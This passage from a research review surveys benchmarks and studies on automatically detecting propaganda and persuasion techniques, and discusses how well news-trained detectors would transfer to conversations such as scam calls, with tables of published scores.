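Teams could enter either of two subtasks. In span identification, a system received an article and had to mark every span that contained a propaganda technique, without naming the technique. In technique classification, it received a span that annotators had marked, along with the full article, and had to choose one of 14 techniques. The few spans with two labels were listed twice, so each entry had one right answer and micro-F1 was the same as accuracy.

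The best span-identification system, from a team at Hitachi, scored 51.74 out of 100. It combined several pretrained models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. A team called ApplicaAI won technique classification with an ensemble of RoBERTa models. To get more training data, it ran an early version of its span finder on 500,000 unlabelled sentences, then trained further models on both the machine and human labels. Its official overall score was 62.07, which the organisers later corrected to 63.74 after finding a bug in their scoring program. Analysing a new article requires both steps, and classification can't recover a span that identification missed, so neither score measures how well the two steps would work together.

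The organisers had cut the list from 18 techniques to 14 because some were so rare. They dropped deliberate vagueness, merged red herring and straw man with whataboutism, and merged bandwagon with *reductio ad Hitlerum*, which means discrediting an idea by associating it with hated people ("Do you know who else was doing that? Hitler!"). They reasoned that both bandwagon and *reductio* point to who else supports an idea, but bandwagon uses those supporters to make the idea attractive, while *reductio* uses them to make it repellent. The 2019 corpus had 66 cases of *reductio* and only 17 of bandwagon, so a system could do well on the merged label without recognising social proof.

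ApplicaAI's system did not do well on it:

| Technique | F1 of the winning system (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Loaded language | 78.27 |
| Name calling | 75.80 |
| Appeal to authority | 48.15 |
| Bandwagon or *reductio ad Hitlerum* | 8.33 |
| All 14 techniques, micro-F1 | 63.74 |

The plain average over its 14 techniques is about 49, some 15 points below the corrected overall score. The 8.33 is unreliable, since the same system scored 80.00 on the same merged label in the development set. The gap presumably arose because both sets had so few cases that a handful of answers decided the result. The best test score on that label was 28.57, from a team in tenth place overall. The competition therefore gives some evidence that a fine-tuned model of 2020 could recognise an appeal to authority once someone had marked the relevant words, but almost no evidence about social proof.

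### Twenty-three techniques in six groups

For SemEval-2023, the organisers revised the list and expanded it to 23, which they now called persuasion techniques. The revised scheme has two levels:

| Group | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | name calling, guilt by association, casting doubt, appeal to hypocrisy, questioning the reputation |
| Justification | flag waving, appeal to authority, appeal to popularity, appeal to values, appeal to fear or prejudice |
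| Simplification | causal oversimplification, false dilemma, consequential oversimplification |
| Distraction | straw man, red herring, whataboutism |
| Call | slogans, conversation killer, appeal to time |
| Manipulative wording | loaded language, obfuscation, exaggeration or minimisation, repetition |

An appeal to authority supports a claim by citing an authority as its source, whether or not that authority knows the subject. An appeal to popularity justifies an idea by saying that everyone agrees with it or that nobody objects. This technique, formerly called bandwagon, has its own label again, and comparisons with Hitler now fall under guilt by association. An appeal to time is an argument that the moment for some action has come. It is the first label in this family related to urgency, although "the time has come to act" mentions no deadline or threatened loss.

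According to SemEval's call for participation, the articles were published between 2020 and mid-2022 and cover subjects such as COVID-19, migration and the war in Ukraine. The training data covered six languages. The English part has 536 articles, the same number as the 2020 corpus, so it is probably that corpus with new labels. Systems had to identify which techniques occurred in each paragraph, which is easier than marking the exact words that use them.

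CheckThat!, a yearly set of competitions on fact-checking, took over the 23 techniques in 2024 and went back to exact spans. Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Persuasion Techniques*, had new test articles labelled in five languages. The percentages below are shares of all labelled spans. Alpha is another chance-corrected measure of agreement, for which Piskorski and colleagues cite 0.667 as the recommended minimum:

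| Language | Spans | Authority | Popularity | Time | Alpha | Best micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,599 | 5.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.168 | 0.092 |
| Bulgarian | 1,732 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.197 | 0.132 |
| Slovene | 4,591 | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.470 | 0.153 |
| Portuguese | 1,727 | 2.6% | 0.6% | 3.1% | 0.587 | 0.132 |
| Arabic | 2,197 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% | not given | 0.301 |

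Social proof is still hard to study with a separate label, because appeal to popularity makes up only one percent of the English spans, or about 26 cases, and the Arabic test set has about two. Ordinary news probably contains fewer, since the language teams looked for articles likely to be rich in persuasion techniques. Some of the variation between languages may come from the annotators. Portuguese has about three times the share of appeals to time that English has, and Piskorski and colleagues found that teams working in different languages sometimes understood a definition differently. The alpha values were calculated before a curator reconciled the labels, but 0.168 for English is still very low.

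Piskorski and colleagues also changed the scoring. They found that most annotators agreed on the technique and differed slightly on where the span ended, and they reasoned that an analyst wouldn't care about a few words. A prediction with the right label therefore gets full credit if it covers at least half of the annotators' span and is no more than twice as long. It gets less credit if it covers less or is longer, and none if it is more than four times as long. In the sentence about the town, "Most of the town" covers 40% of the bandwagon span and scores 0.4, which makes the detector's F1 0.82. Adding one word, "Most of the town has", covers exactly half and raises F1 to 1. Under the 2019 formula, that extra word would raise F1 only from 0.78 to 0.81. F1 scores from the two competitions would therefore not be comparable even on identical articles.

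Despite the more generous rule, the scores were very low. The best English system, from the team UniBO, used one fine-tuned BERT-type model to pick out sentences and 23 more, one for each technique, to find the techniques within them. After the competition, the organisers entered their own classifier, based on the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa, and it had the best micro-F1 in Bulgarian, Slovene and Portuguese. The same classifier would have placed roughly first to third on the paragraph-level SemEval-2023 test, which makes it a strong model for its time. The change from paragraphs to spans therefore probably explains much of the drop, though the classifier also faced new languages and a new topic, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

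The Arabic result is barely an exception, because loaded language makes up 61% of the Arabic labels and a system that handles this one technique tolerably gets a decent micro-F1. The winning Arabic system, a multilingual BERT model, had a macro-F1 of 0.080. Only two of the 23 registered teams submitted a system, so these results are weak evidence of how well a determined effort could have done, even in 2024.

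### Language models against fine-tuned classifiers

All the systems so far were trained on the labelled spans. A general language model needs only the definitions, which should help with a technique that has 13 training examples, but it is unclear from the published comparisons whether it does.

Jose and Greenstadt (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on the Propaganda Techniques Corpus. They gave each model an article and the definition of one technique, and asked it to return every phrase that used the technique. To save money, they tested only six of the more common techniques, excluding appeal to authority and bandwagon. They tried several styles of prompt, including some with a worked example and some that asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 got the best result, a macro-F1 of 0.16, with a prompt that made it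 explain the technique before answering. GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on the corpus scored 0.11.

Jose and Greenstadt compare this with a macro-F1 of 0.67 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa system and conclude that the language models perform inadequately. The comparison is misleading because the tasks differ. The six scores behind the 0.67 match those of ApplicaAI's system on the SemEval-2020 development set, where it received the annotators' spans and only had to name the technique. GPT-4 had to find the phrases itself. A fairer comparison is with the multi-granularity network from 2019, which also had to find its own spans. They report 0.14 for it, slightly below GPT-4. The network was better at loaded language (0.40 against at most 0.28 for the language models), but it scored 0 on name calling, where GPT-4 reached 0.31.

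The language models mostly flagged too much. With instructions alone, GPT-4 found about half of the exaggerations, but only about 4% of what it flagged matched the annotators' spans. Jose and Greenstadt wonder whether the models were finding real cases that the annotators missed. Some of the unmatched flags may well be correct, given how often one annotator missed what another saw, but there were more than 20 of them for every match, and it is hard to believe that they all are.

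*Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) compares more models and reaches a more favourable conclusion. It uses the SemEval-2020 articles but changes the task. Each model received a whole article and had to list which of the 14 techniques occurred anywhere in it. Two fine-tuned classifiers, based on DeBERTa V3 and XLM-RoBERTa, scored 63.18 and 62.33 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the 17 prompted models with 63.62, effectively tied with DeBERTa. The paper presents these scores as new records for the SemEval-2020 task because they exceed the official winning score of 62.07. However, they fall just short of the corrected score, and the original task was a different problem, in which systems chose a label for a given span.

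At the level of the article, the common techniques become almost trivial. An article of 900 words from these outlets is very likely to contain loaded language somewhere, and a program that always answered yes would probably score well on it. The rarer techniques are more informative:

| Model | Overall (of 100) | Loaded language | Appeal to authority | Bandwagon or *reductio ad Hitlerum* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
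| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.62 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.10 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 59.44 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.94 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.28 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3 | 27.38 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best of the prompted models on authority, despite a poor overall score, and GPT-4 was the best on the merged bandwagon label, with 0.21. *Unmasking Propaganda* describes the overall figures as macro-F1, but they appear to be micro-F1, because the plain average over the 14 techniques for Gemini 2.5 Flash is only about 0.52. The paper doesn't give per-technique scores for DeBERTa, so it remains unclear whether prompting helps with the rare labels, where it had the most potential to help.

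The prompt strongly affected how freely a model applied the labels. When Creanga and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to explain each choice, its recall rose from 71% to 95%, but its precision fell from 54% to 37%, evidently because it could produce a justification for nearly every label. A version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on the corpus applied the labels more sparingly, with 72% precision and 45% recall.

The study appeared in October 2026, but the most recent models in it are GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have replaced all those tested in either pair of experiments, so the rankings are now of historical interest. The corpus is also old enough to be in any recent model's training data, as Creanga and colleagues acknowledge, so a higher score from a current model on the same 536 articles could partly reflect memorization.

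### A classifier in a journalist's browser

Fact-checkers already use a classifier trained on the 23 techniques. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the University of Sheffield and the French news agency AFP. The tool is part of a browser extension with more than 140,000 users. When a journalist submits an article's URL, the assistant extracts the text and runs several classifiers on it, including one for persuasion techniques. It then highlights the sentences where that classifier detected a technique. The journalist can hover over a sentence to see the technique's name and use a slider to set the minimum classifier confidence for highlighting.

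The classifier has a micro-F1 of 41.8 and a macro-F1 of 23.7 out of 100, averaged over nine languages, three of which were absent from its training data. It probably labels text paragraph by paragraph, as in SemEval-2023. The Sheffield group's entry in that competition came second in English, according to KInIT, a Slovak research institute that also took part, so careless work does not explain the low scores. The article-topic classifier, which sits in a neighbouring tab with the same kind of highlighting, has a macro-F1 of 59.9.

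Milner and colleagues asked 72 people at a fact-checking conference to rate the assistant, and the average was 3.56 out of 5. That rating covers the whole tool, which also searches databases of debunked claims and checks images. Nobody has reported how often the persuasion highlights helped or misled a user. Users asked for explanations, so Milner and colleagues added pop-ups that describe what each classifier measures. This follows the SemEval-2020 paper's advice that such systems should teach readers to spot techniques for themselves and make clear that some of what looks like propaganda isn't. But the macro-F1 is far below the micro-F1, which means the classifier performs much worse on rare labels than on common ones. Without a score for each technique, a journalist can't tell whether a sentence marked "appeal to popularity" is worth checking.

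## Using propaganda labels outside the news

Developers who want to find authority, urgency and social proof in conversations might reuse a propaganda detector, because labelled news corpora already exist and three of the techniques they label look like close matches. A scam call, unlike a news article, has a single target who can answer back. Reuse works only if the labels mean the same thing in both settings and the detector still recognises the techniques in a different kind of text.

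### Propaganda techniques and Cialdini's principles

Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, print the definitions that their annotators followed, nearly all of which come from the SemEval-2023 scheme. They match Cialdini's seven principles only in part:

| Cialdini's principle | Closest propaganda technique | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
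| Authority | Appeal to authority | The technique backs a claim; the tactic can also back an order |
| Social proof | Appeal to popularity (formerly bandwagon) | The technique needs "everyone" or "nobody"; the tactic can rest on one similar person |
| Scarcity, including urgency | Appeal to time | The technique needs no deadline or shortage |
| Unity | Flag waving | Fairly close, since both appeal to a shared group |
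| Liking | None | |
| Reciprocation | None | |
| Commitment and consistency | None | |

Some labels come close to the missing principles of liking and commitment, but none resembles reciprocation. Name calling covers praise as well as insults, but the praise is for the subject of the text, whereas a scammer who uses liking flatters the target. Appeal to hypocrisy is about consistency, but a politician uses it to accuse a rival of changing position, whereas a salesperson who uses commitment reminds the customer of their own words ("You told me safety came first"). *An Unsupervised Domain-Independent Framework for Automated Detection of Persuasion Tactics in Text* (2019) reports that Young and colleagues used separate labels for reciprocity, commitment, consistency and liking when they applied Cialdini's scheme to hostage negotiations.

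Even the three apparent matches come apart when the speaker wants an action rather than agreement. Here are four lines from an invented phone call:

| Line | Tactic | Propaganda technique |
|---|---|---|
| "The tax office has confirmed that you owe £840." | Authority | Appeal to authority |
| "I'm a senior officer there, so stay on the line." | Authority | Unclear |
| "Your neighbour Mrs Hale paid hers this morning." | Social proof | Probably none |
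| "You have until six o'clock." | Urgency | None |

The claim about the £840 is easy to label because it rests on an institution's word. "Stay on the line" is harder because it is an order. Piskorski and colleagues count speakers who cite themselves as an authority, but their definition requires the authority to justify "some claim or conclusion", so an annotator would have to decide whether an order qualifies. The line would get no label under the 2019 news definition, which requires a claim. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for scams, because scammers often pose as officials to make people act.

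Mrs Hale is one neighbour, not "everyone", but one similar person was enough to influence people in the lost-wallet study. The caller sets a six o'clock deadline but doesn't argue that the time is right. If the caller added "or we issue a warrant", an annotator might label it an appeal to fear.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an appeal to authority. The Slavic annotators marked appeals to both valid and invalid authorities, as long as the text relied on the authority's weight and didn't merely name a source. *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (2024) uses a narrower definition for several datasets, including news propaganda, that covers only questionable authorities, such as people with irrelevant expertise, and exempts scientific consensus. A detector that followed this definition closely would miss someone convincingly impersonating the tax office, because the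 tax office is a relevant authority on tax.

### Parliamentary debates and Telegram posts

Parliamentary debates are closer to conversation than news is, because speakers address and respond to their opponents. The Slavic corpus has 132 documents from debates in the Bulgarian and Polish parliaments, plus 90 documents of Russian posts from the messaging platform Telegram. Two annotators labelled each document and a curator corrected the result. They looked for 25 techniques, the 23 from SemEval-2023 plus appeal to pity and false equivalence, and marked 7,412 instances. In one instance, marked as an appeal to popularity, a Bulgarian speaker reminds opponents of a survey he has already mentioned, in which 78% of citizens opposed sending weapons to Ukraine, and accuses them of doing the opposite.

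Piskorski and colleagues tested two kinds of trained classifier on the individual techniques. The simpler one, a support vector machine, received a labelled span without its context and had to name the technique from short sequences of letters. The other was a fine-tuned BERT-type model, one for each language, which had to label whole sentences, including many that contained no technique:

| Technique | Language | Labelled spans | F1 for naming a given span | Test sentences with the technique | F1 for labelling sentences |
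|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | Bulgarian | 31 | 0.11 | 6 | 0 |
| Appeal to authority | Polish | 89 | 0.28 | 12 | 0.61 |
| Appeal to authority | Russian | 18 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Appeal to popularity | Bulgarian | 57 | 0.22 | 3 | 0 |
| Appeal to popularity | Polish | 71 | 0.09 | 8 | 0.17 |
| Appeal to popularity | Russian | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Appeal to time | Bulgarian | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
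| Appeal to time | Polish | 55 | 0.14 | 8 | 0.33 |
| Appeal to time | Russian | 11 | 0.15 | 3 | 0 |

The three techniques make up about 5% of the labelled spans. (The published counts for all 25 techniques add up to 7,091, short of 7,412, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) The only respectable score is 0.61, for authority in Polish, and it is based on 12 sentences. Finding seven of the 12, with four false alarms, would produce that score, and finding one more would raise it to 0.67. The Polish model was also trained on more examples, with 71 sentences that appealed to authority against 35 in Bulgarian. Over all techniques, the fine-tuned models had a macro-F1 of 0.24 in Bulgarian, 0.23 in Polish and 0.07 in Russian. Piskorski and colleagues present these models as baselines that show how hard the task is, not as the best possible results.

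They also tested five language models zero-shot, but only on finding the six broad groups of techniques in single sentences. For "justification", which includes authority and popularity along with three other techniques, F1 ranged from 0 (GPT-4o mini in Russian) to 0.38 (Gemini 2.0 Flash in Polish). For "call", which includes appeals to time, F1 ranged from 0.10 to 0.27. Newer models have replaced all five, and scores for groups this broad show little about how well a model detects any one technique.

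The annotators had the most trouble with techniques that depend on context. To recognise whataboutism or a red herring, they had to remember the original issue and notice that the speaker had left it, which is hard in a complex debate where the new topic also feels relevant. A straw man slightly distorts what an opponent said, so annotators had to remember the opponent's words. False equivalence, oversimplification and deliberate vagueness were also hard, but more because they require knowledge of the subject or close attention to what is missing.

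The sentence models scored 0.40 on red herrings in both Bulgarian and Polish, even though a single sentence can't show that the speaker has changed the subject. The test sets had only 15 such sentences in Bulgarian and seven in Polish, so the scores may be due to chance. The models may also have learned which subjects politicians often switch to. The straw man scores, 0.29 in Bulgarian and 0 in the other two languages, fit the annotators' experience better.

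A competition on the same kind of material came closer to testing whether training on news carries over. In *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025), teams received the older news and meme corpora and a small extra set of debates and social media posts. Their systems had to list the techniques in each paragraph of new documents, most of them parliamentary debates. The best macro-F1 ranged from 0.21 in Russian to 0.36 in Croatian. Croatian is the most interesting case because the extra set contained no Croatian text, but the Croatian test set had only 74 paragraphs. Since teams could train on debates in the other languages, the results don't show how a system trained only on news would have done.

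Another competition that year offered many more examples of social proof. *The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation* (Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi, 2025) used 9,557 Ukrainian- and Russian-language posts from Ukrainian Telegram channels, which media experts labelled with ten techniques. Bandwagon appears in 393 posts, about 4%, whereas the original news corpus had 17 cases. The list has no label for authority or urgency, but it includes cherry picking, which the news corpus left out under the name "card stacking".

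The winning team fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, and reached a macro-F1 of 0.49 for naming the techniques in each post. Its F1 for marking manipulative spans of any kind was 0.64. Kyslyi and colleagues don't give a separate score for bandwagon. They also acknowledge that posts from the same channels and the same period appear in both the training and test sets, so posts from a new channel would probably be harder to label.

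### From news to advertisements

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested transfer more directly in *Spotting Persuasion*. They trained a version of XLNet, a pretrained language model of BERT's generation, on news from SemEval-2023. On the 23 techniques in English news, it had a micro-F1 of 40.6 out of 100 and a macro-F1 of 21.8, slightly better than the published systems they compared it with. They then tested the model on Facebook advertisements from the 2022 Australian federal election, using the simpler task of classifying sentences as persuasive or neutral.

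The news-trained model classified 98 of 165 test sentences correctly (59.4%). A program that always answered "persuasive" would have got about 92 right, because about 56% of the labelled sentences were persuasive. When Meguellati and colleagues trained the same kind of model on 493 sentences from the advertisements instead, its accuracy was 82.4%. Two simpler models showed a similar pattern, with accuracy of 55% and 56% after training on news and 79% and 76% after training on advertisements.

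The change of genre is only one possible reason for the 23-point gap. Meguellati and colleagues had labelled the advertisements under a different scheme before SemEval-2023 came out, then merged both sets of labels into persuasive and neutral. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from different definitions of persuasive. The four annotators also labelled the advertisements unusually consistently (a kappa of 0.86), which makes a high score easier to reach. More broadly, *ProBel* (2026) notes that propaganda datasets differ in their tasks, languages and labelling methods, which makes controlled studies of transfer difficult.

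Other researchers have assumed that transfer works. In *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) applied a classifier trained on SemEval-2023 news to disinformation about Islam, COVID-19, climate change and the war in Ukraine. They report that the odds of an appeal to authority were 11 times higher in the climate texts than the average for the other three topics. Their example cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to argue that temperature forecasts were too high.

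Leite and colleagues don't report checking the classifier's labels on the new texts. Climate texts often mention the IPCC, NASA and the United Nations, and a classifier might mark these names even when the writer isn't citing them for support. The climate set has only 254 sentences. To make the analysis more reliable, they dropped techniques that made up less than 2% of the training labels, which removed appeal to popularity and appeal to time.

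### Text written by language models

In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) studied which techniques language models use when asked for propaganda. They trained six RoBERTa classifiers on the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, each to detect one technique in a sentence: name calling, loaded language, doubt, appeal to fear, flag waving, or exaggeration and minimisation. They at least partly checked these classifiers on the text the language models wrote. The six techniques are common in news propaganda, but none of them is authority, social proof or urgency.

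Jose and colleagues achieved an average F1 of 0.82 when classifying news sentences, compared with 0.30 when finding exact phrases. Classifying sentences is easier, but the training method may also have helped. They discarded some of the sentences without a technique to give the classifiers a more even mix. If the test sentences had a similar mix, precision would be lower in ordinary articles, where most sentences don't use a given technique. A separate RoBERTa classifier labeled entire articles as propaganda or not, with an F1 of 0.98.

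Jose and colleagues then extracted the main claims of 1,000 news articles and had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 write propaganda and neutral articles about them. The article classifier marked 99% of the propaganda from GPT-4o and Mistral as propaganda, and 77% of Llama's. It also marked 14% of Llama's neutral articles and 25% of Mistral's as propaganda. According to the technique classifiers, all three models used more loaded language, exaggeration and flag waving than human propagandists. GPT-4o used about four times as many appeals to fear as people did, and Llama and Mistral used less name calling.

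The prompt partly explains this, because it asked the models for an extreme viewpoint, bold claims and "a passionate and urgent tone", which is close to asking for loaded language and exaggeration. The human articles were written without such instructions. The lack of a label for urgency is also regrettable, since the prompt explicitly told the models to sound urgent.

To check the classifiers, three annotators from the research group labelled 200 of Llama's articles without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed almost perfectly with the article classifier. For the techniques, Jose and colleagues compared how many instances each annotator and the classifier had found per article, using a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses:

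| Technique | F1 on news sentences | Agreement between annotators on Llama's articles | Agreement between classifier and annotators on Llama's articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.80 | 0.66–0.77 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.79 | 0.77–0.78 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Name calling | 0.84 | 0.62–0.63 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Flag waving | 0.92 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.40–0.49 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.27–0.60 |
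| Doubt | 0.76 | 0.30–0.46 | 0.03–0.37 |

The classifier for loaded language agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The one for appeals to fear did much worse, and Jose and colleagues dropped the doubt technique from the analysis. Scores on news were a poor guide to these results, since flag waving had the highest F1 there but one of the weaker levels of agreement on the new text. Even the better agreement figures come from a lenient measure, which compares only counts. A classifier that marked three wrong sentences in an article with three real cases would get full credit. Nobody checked the technique labels on articles by GPT-4o or Mistral, so the comparisons between models rest on the assumption that the classifiers work equally well on text from all three.

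The classifiers would probably raise many more false alarms in phone conversations than in news, because the language they wrongly marked is common in calls. The doubt classifier mostly marked questions, which people on the phone ask all the time. The flag-waving classifier marked phrases such as "our state", even in "praying for our state following the earthquake", and callers say "our" about their families and employers. The name-calling classifier marked insults that a reporter was only quoting, and callers also repeat what others have said.

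Jose and colleagues also used the detectors to measure whether fine-tuning reduces propaganda. They fine-tuned Llama with a method called ORPO, which rewards the neutral version of an article and penalises the propagandistic one. When they asked the fine-tuned model for propaganda, the share of its articles marked as propaganda fell from 77% to 10%, and the average number of techniques per article fell from 24.1 to 1.8. Two annotators read 50 of the new articles and agreed with the classifier on nearly all of them. Newer models have since replaced all three models originally used to write articles.

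### Labels for the writer's goal and the reader's feelings

*PropaInsight* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) adds two kinds of label to the techniques, because knowing that a text contains flag waving doesn't reveal what the writer wants. An "appeal" describes the feelings a passage stirs up in readers or where it directs their attention, and an "intent" is a free-text sentence about the goal of the whole article. Annotators added these labels to 79 articles from the existing news corpus. For appeals, they could accept or rewrite suggestions from GPT-4. Each task had only one annotator, so there is no measure of agreement.

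Intent seems especially relevant to scams, because a bank and a thief can send the same warning with different goals. But the annotators inferred intent from the article itself, which works for a partisan column whose author wants readers to know where it stands but would fail with a thief who copies the bank's wording. Liu and colleagues scored each model's description of the intent by how close in meaning it was to the reference description. These scores are also hard to interpret, because every system they tried, trained or untrained, scored between about 0.84 and 0.88.

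Liu and colleagues added 1,090 synthetic articles, which GPT-4 produced by rewriting summaries of real news and inserting randomly chosen techniques. The multi-granularity network from 2019 had a macro-F1 of 0.21 for naming techniques in the human-labelled articles. Further training on synthetic articles about politics raised it to 0.30. The network scored 0.59 on synthetic articles about the war in Ukraine after training on others of the same kind. Liu and colleagues did not check whether GPT-4 also used techniques outside the marked passages, so that test partly measures how well a network recognises GPT-4's insertions. In all these experiments, the models had already trained on some articles from the target set, and all the texts were news.

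### What a test on dialogue would need

No published study seems to have trained a detector only on news propaganda and then tested it on conversations between two people. *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* (Alhindi, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. It trained T5, a pretrained language model, on five datasets of fallacies, which are arguments that seem valid but aren't. One was the news propaganda corpus, and another was Argotario, a collection of question-and-answer pairs in which the model had to name the fallacy in the answer. A mid-sized T5 trained only on Argotario had a macro-F1 of 0.14 on that dataset. Trained on all five datasets, it reached 0.59, and a larger version reached 0.64.

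This is encouraging, but the method included training on Argotario, and the other datasets also contained some dialogue. T5 did unusually badly when trained on Argotario alone, since BERT reached 0.38 with the same training data. A single answer is also a very short conversation, and each answer had one of only five labels. A larger model didn't consistently improve results on irrelevant authority, which Alhindi and colleagues attribute to the datasets defining the fallacy differently.

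A test should separate the effect of the new genre from the effect of the new definitions, which Meguellati and colleagues' experiment couldn't do. Annotators could label the same conversations twice, first with the propaganda guidelines and then with definitions of authority, urgency and social proof. Suppose a detector's F1 for authority were 0.60 on news, 0.45 on conversations under the propaganda guidelines and 0.25 on those conversations under the tactic's definition. Better training on conversational language might recover some of the first drop but not the second, because the detector would still be trained on a different definition of authority. The test should also report precision and recall, because base rates will probably differ too.

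The test would have to use the detector unchanged, with the same thresholds as on news and no examples of dialogue. The detector should label each turn twice, once alone and once with the history the annotators saw. The test data would also need legitimate calls from banks and tax offices, just as *Lumen* needed legitimate emails.

Rare tactics require a lot of labelling. Estimating recall to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real cases, so if one turn in a hundred contains social proof, around 10,000 turns must be labelled twice. It would also be worth comparing the result with a current language model given only the definitions, and with a detector trained on a small set of conversations. In the advertising study, 493 sentences of the right kind were far more useful than a news corpus. But those sentences had only two labels, both common, whereas 493 turns of conversation might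 contain only five cases of social proof.

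## Dialogues labelled for influence by human annotators

Annotators labelled conversations with Cialdini's principles well before anyone marked propaganda spans in the news. Gilbert (2010) used 37 transcripts of hostage negotiations in *Persuasion detection in conversation*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Later researchers have used film dialogue, reality television and conversations written by language models. All of them had to find enough examples of influence and get annotators to agree on the labels.

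### Hostage negotiations

Three annotators labelled the transcripts turn by turn, according to AcaWiki's *Persuasion detection in conversation*, a summary of the thesis. If a turn used several principles, they ranked them by importance. In the first round, average kappa was only about 0.41 on transcripts of more than 200 utterances. One problem was an extra label for giving reasons, which the annotators found hard to apply. They were also inconsistent about the hostage takers, who were trying to persuade the police in return.

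Gilbert dropped the label that marked reasons, added "other" for persuasion that fitted none of the principles, and improved the definitions and examples. Average kappa rose to 0.78. Some of the gain comes from removing a difficult labelling decision and some may come from practice, so the rise doesn't mean that the annotators became twice as good at recognising authority.

Young, Martell and colleagues described the corpus in a 2011 paper. According to AcaWiki's *A microtext corpus for persuasion detection in dialog*, they chose negotiations because Twitter, text messages and chat rooms contained few direct attempts to persuade. Even when the police were trying to talk someone into surrendering, fewer than 12% of the 18,847 utterances were persuasive. That figure covers eight labels, each of which would have about 280 examples if they were equally common.

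The researchers trained three kinds of simple statistical classifier on single words and on pairs of words up to a few words apart. The pairs that best predicted persuasion included "your family", "that gun" and "I guarantee". The words that counted most strongly against it included "hello", "jesus" and "seals". The last two presumably come from the 1993 siege in Waco, Texas, where the leader of the Branch Davidian sect talked to the FBI at length about the Book of Revelation. In *Machine learning techniques for persuasion detection in conversation*, Ortiz (2010) tested the same three kinds of classifier on the corpus and found that the Waco transcripts differed significantly from the rest. All three beat the baseline F-score, but Ortiz judged them not good enough for practical use. A classifier that relies on phrases such as "that gun" would also not help detect a phone scammer posing as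 a tax official.

Urgency can be rare even when one speaker is trying to persuade the other. *Persuasion for Good* (2019) includes 300 conversations about donating to charity that researchers labelled with ten persuasion strategies, such as appeals and personal questions. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), language models labelled charity dialogues with 41 strategies. "Threat / pressure" and "urgency / scarcity" together made up 0.2% of the persuaders' turns, or about 20 of roughly 10,600, so these dialogues are a poor source of examples of either.

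### Fifty-eight techniques in Polish

The makers of newer datasets have mostly started with dialogues chosen or written to contain influence. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling SITT*, compiled a Social Influence Technique Taxonomy of 58 techniques in nine categories. It draws on Cialdini but mainly on a review of experiments by Dolinski and Grzyb. The three tactics all have a counterpart:

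| Tactic | Closest technique | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Authority of person or science | Authority (its only technique) |
| Social proof | Everyone knows it | Social norms |
| Urgency | Unavailability | Context |

"Unavailability" covers anything limited in time or quantity, so it merges urgency with scarcity, as *Lumen* did. Its example is a promotion that ends on July 14 and has limited stock.

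The dataset has 746 dialogues with an average of 6.5 turns. Of these, 488 came from films, 99 came from another persuasion dataset, and GPT-4o wrote the other 159 to illustrate particular techniques. The researchers translated the borrowed dialogues into Polish and edited them to bring out possible influence. They describe the result as "real-life" conversation, which overstates how natural the dialogues are.

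Eleven annotators, a mix of graduate students and professionals with an average age of 23, each specialised in two categories. GPT-4o first predicted which categories a dialogue contained, and this prediction determined which specialists read the dialogue. They marked the sentences that used techniques from their own categories and ticked any other categories they noticed. Three senior experts then checked at least a tenth of each annotator's work and judged 87% of it correct on average, ranging from 73% to 100%.

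This division of labour saved effort but probably left gaps in the labels. If GPT-4o missed an appeal to authority, the dialogue might never reach an authority specialist, and the appeal would go unlabelled. If a model later detected it, that correct answer would be counted as a false positive.

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues tested five models in two steps. Each model first received a whole dialogue with definitions and examples of the nine categories, and listed the ones it found. It then chose among the techniques in those categories only. The scores are micro-F1 for whole dialogues:

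| Model | Categories, Polish | Categories, English | Techniques, Polish | Techniques, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| PLLuM 8x7B (Polish only) | 0.14 | – | 0.04 | – |

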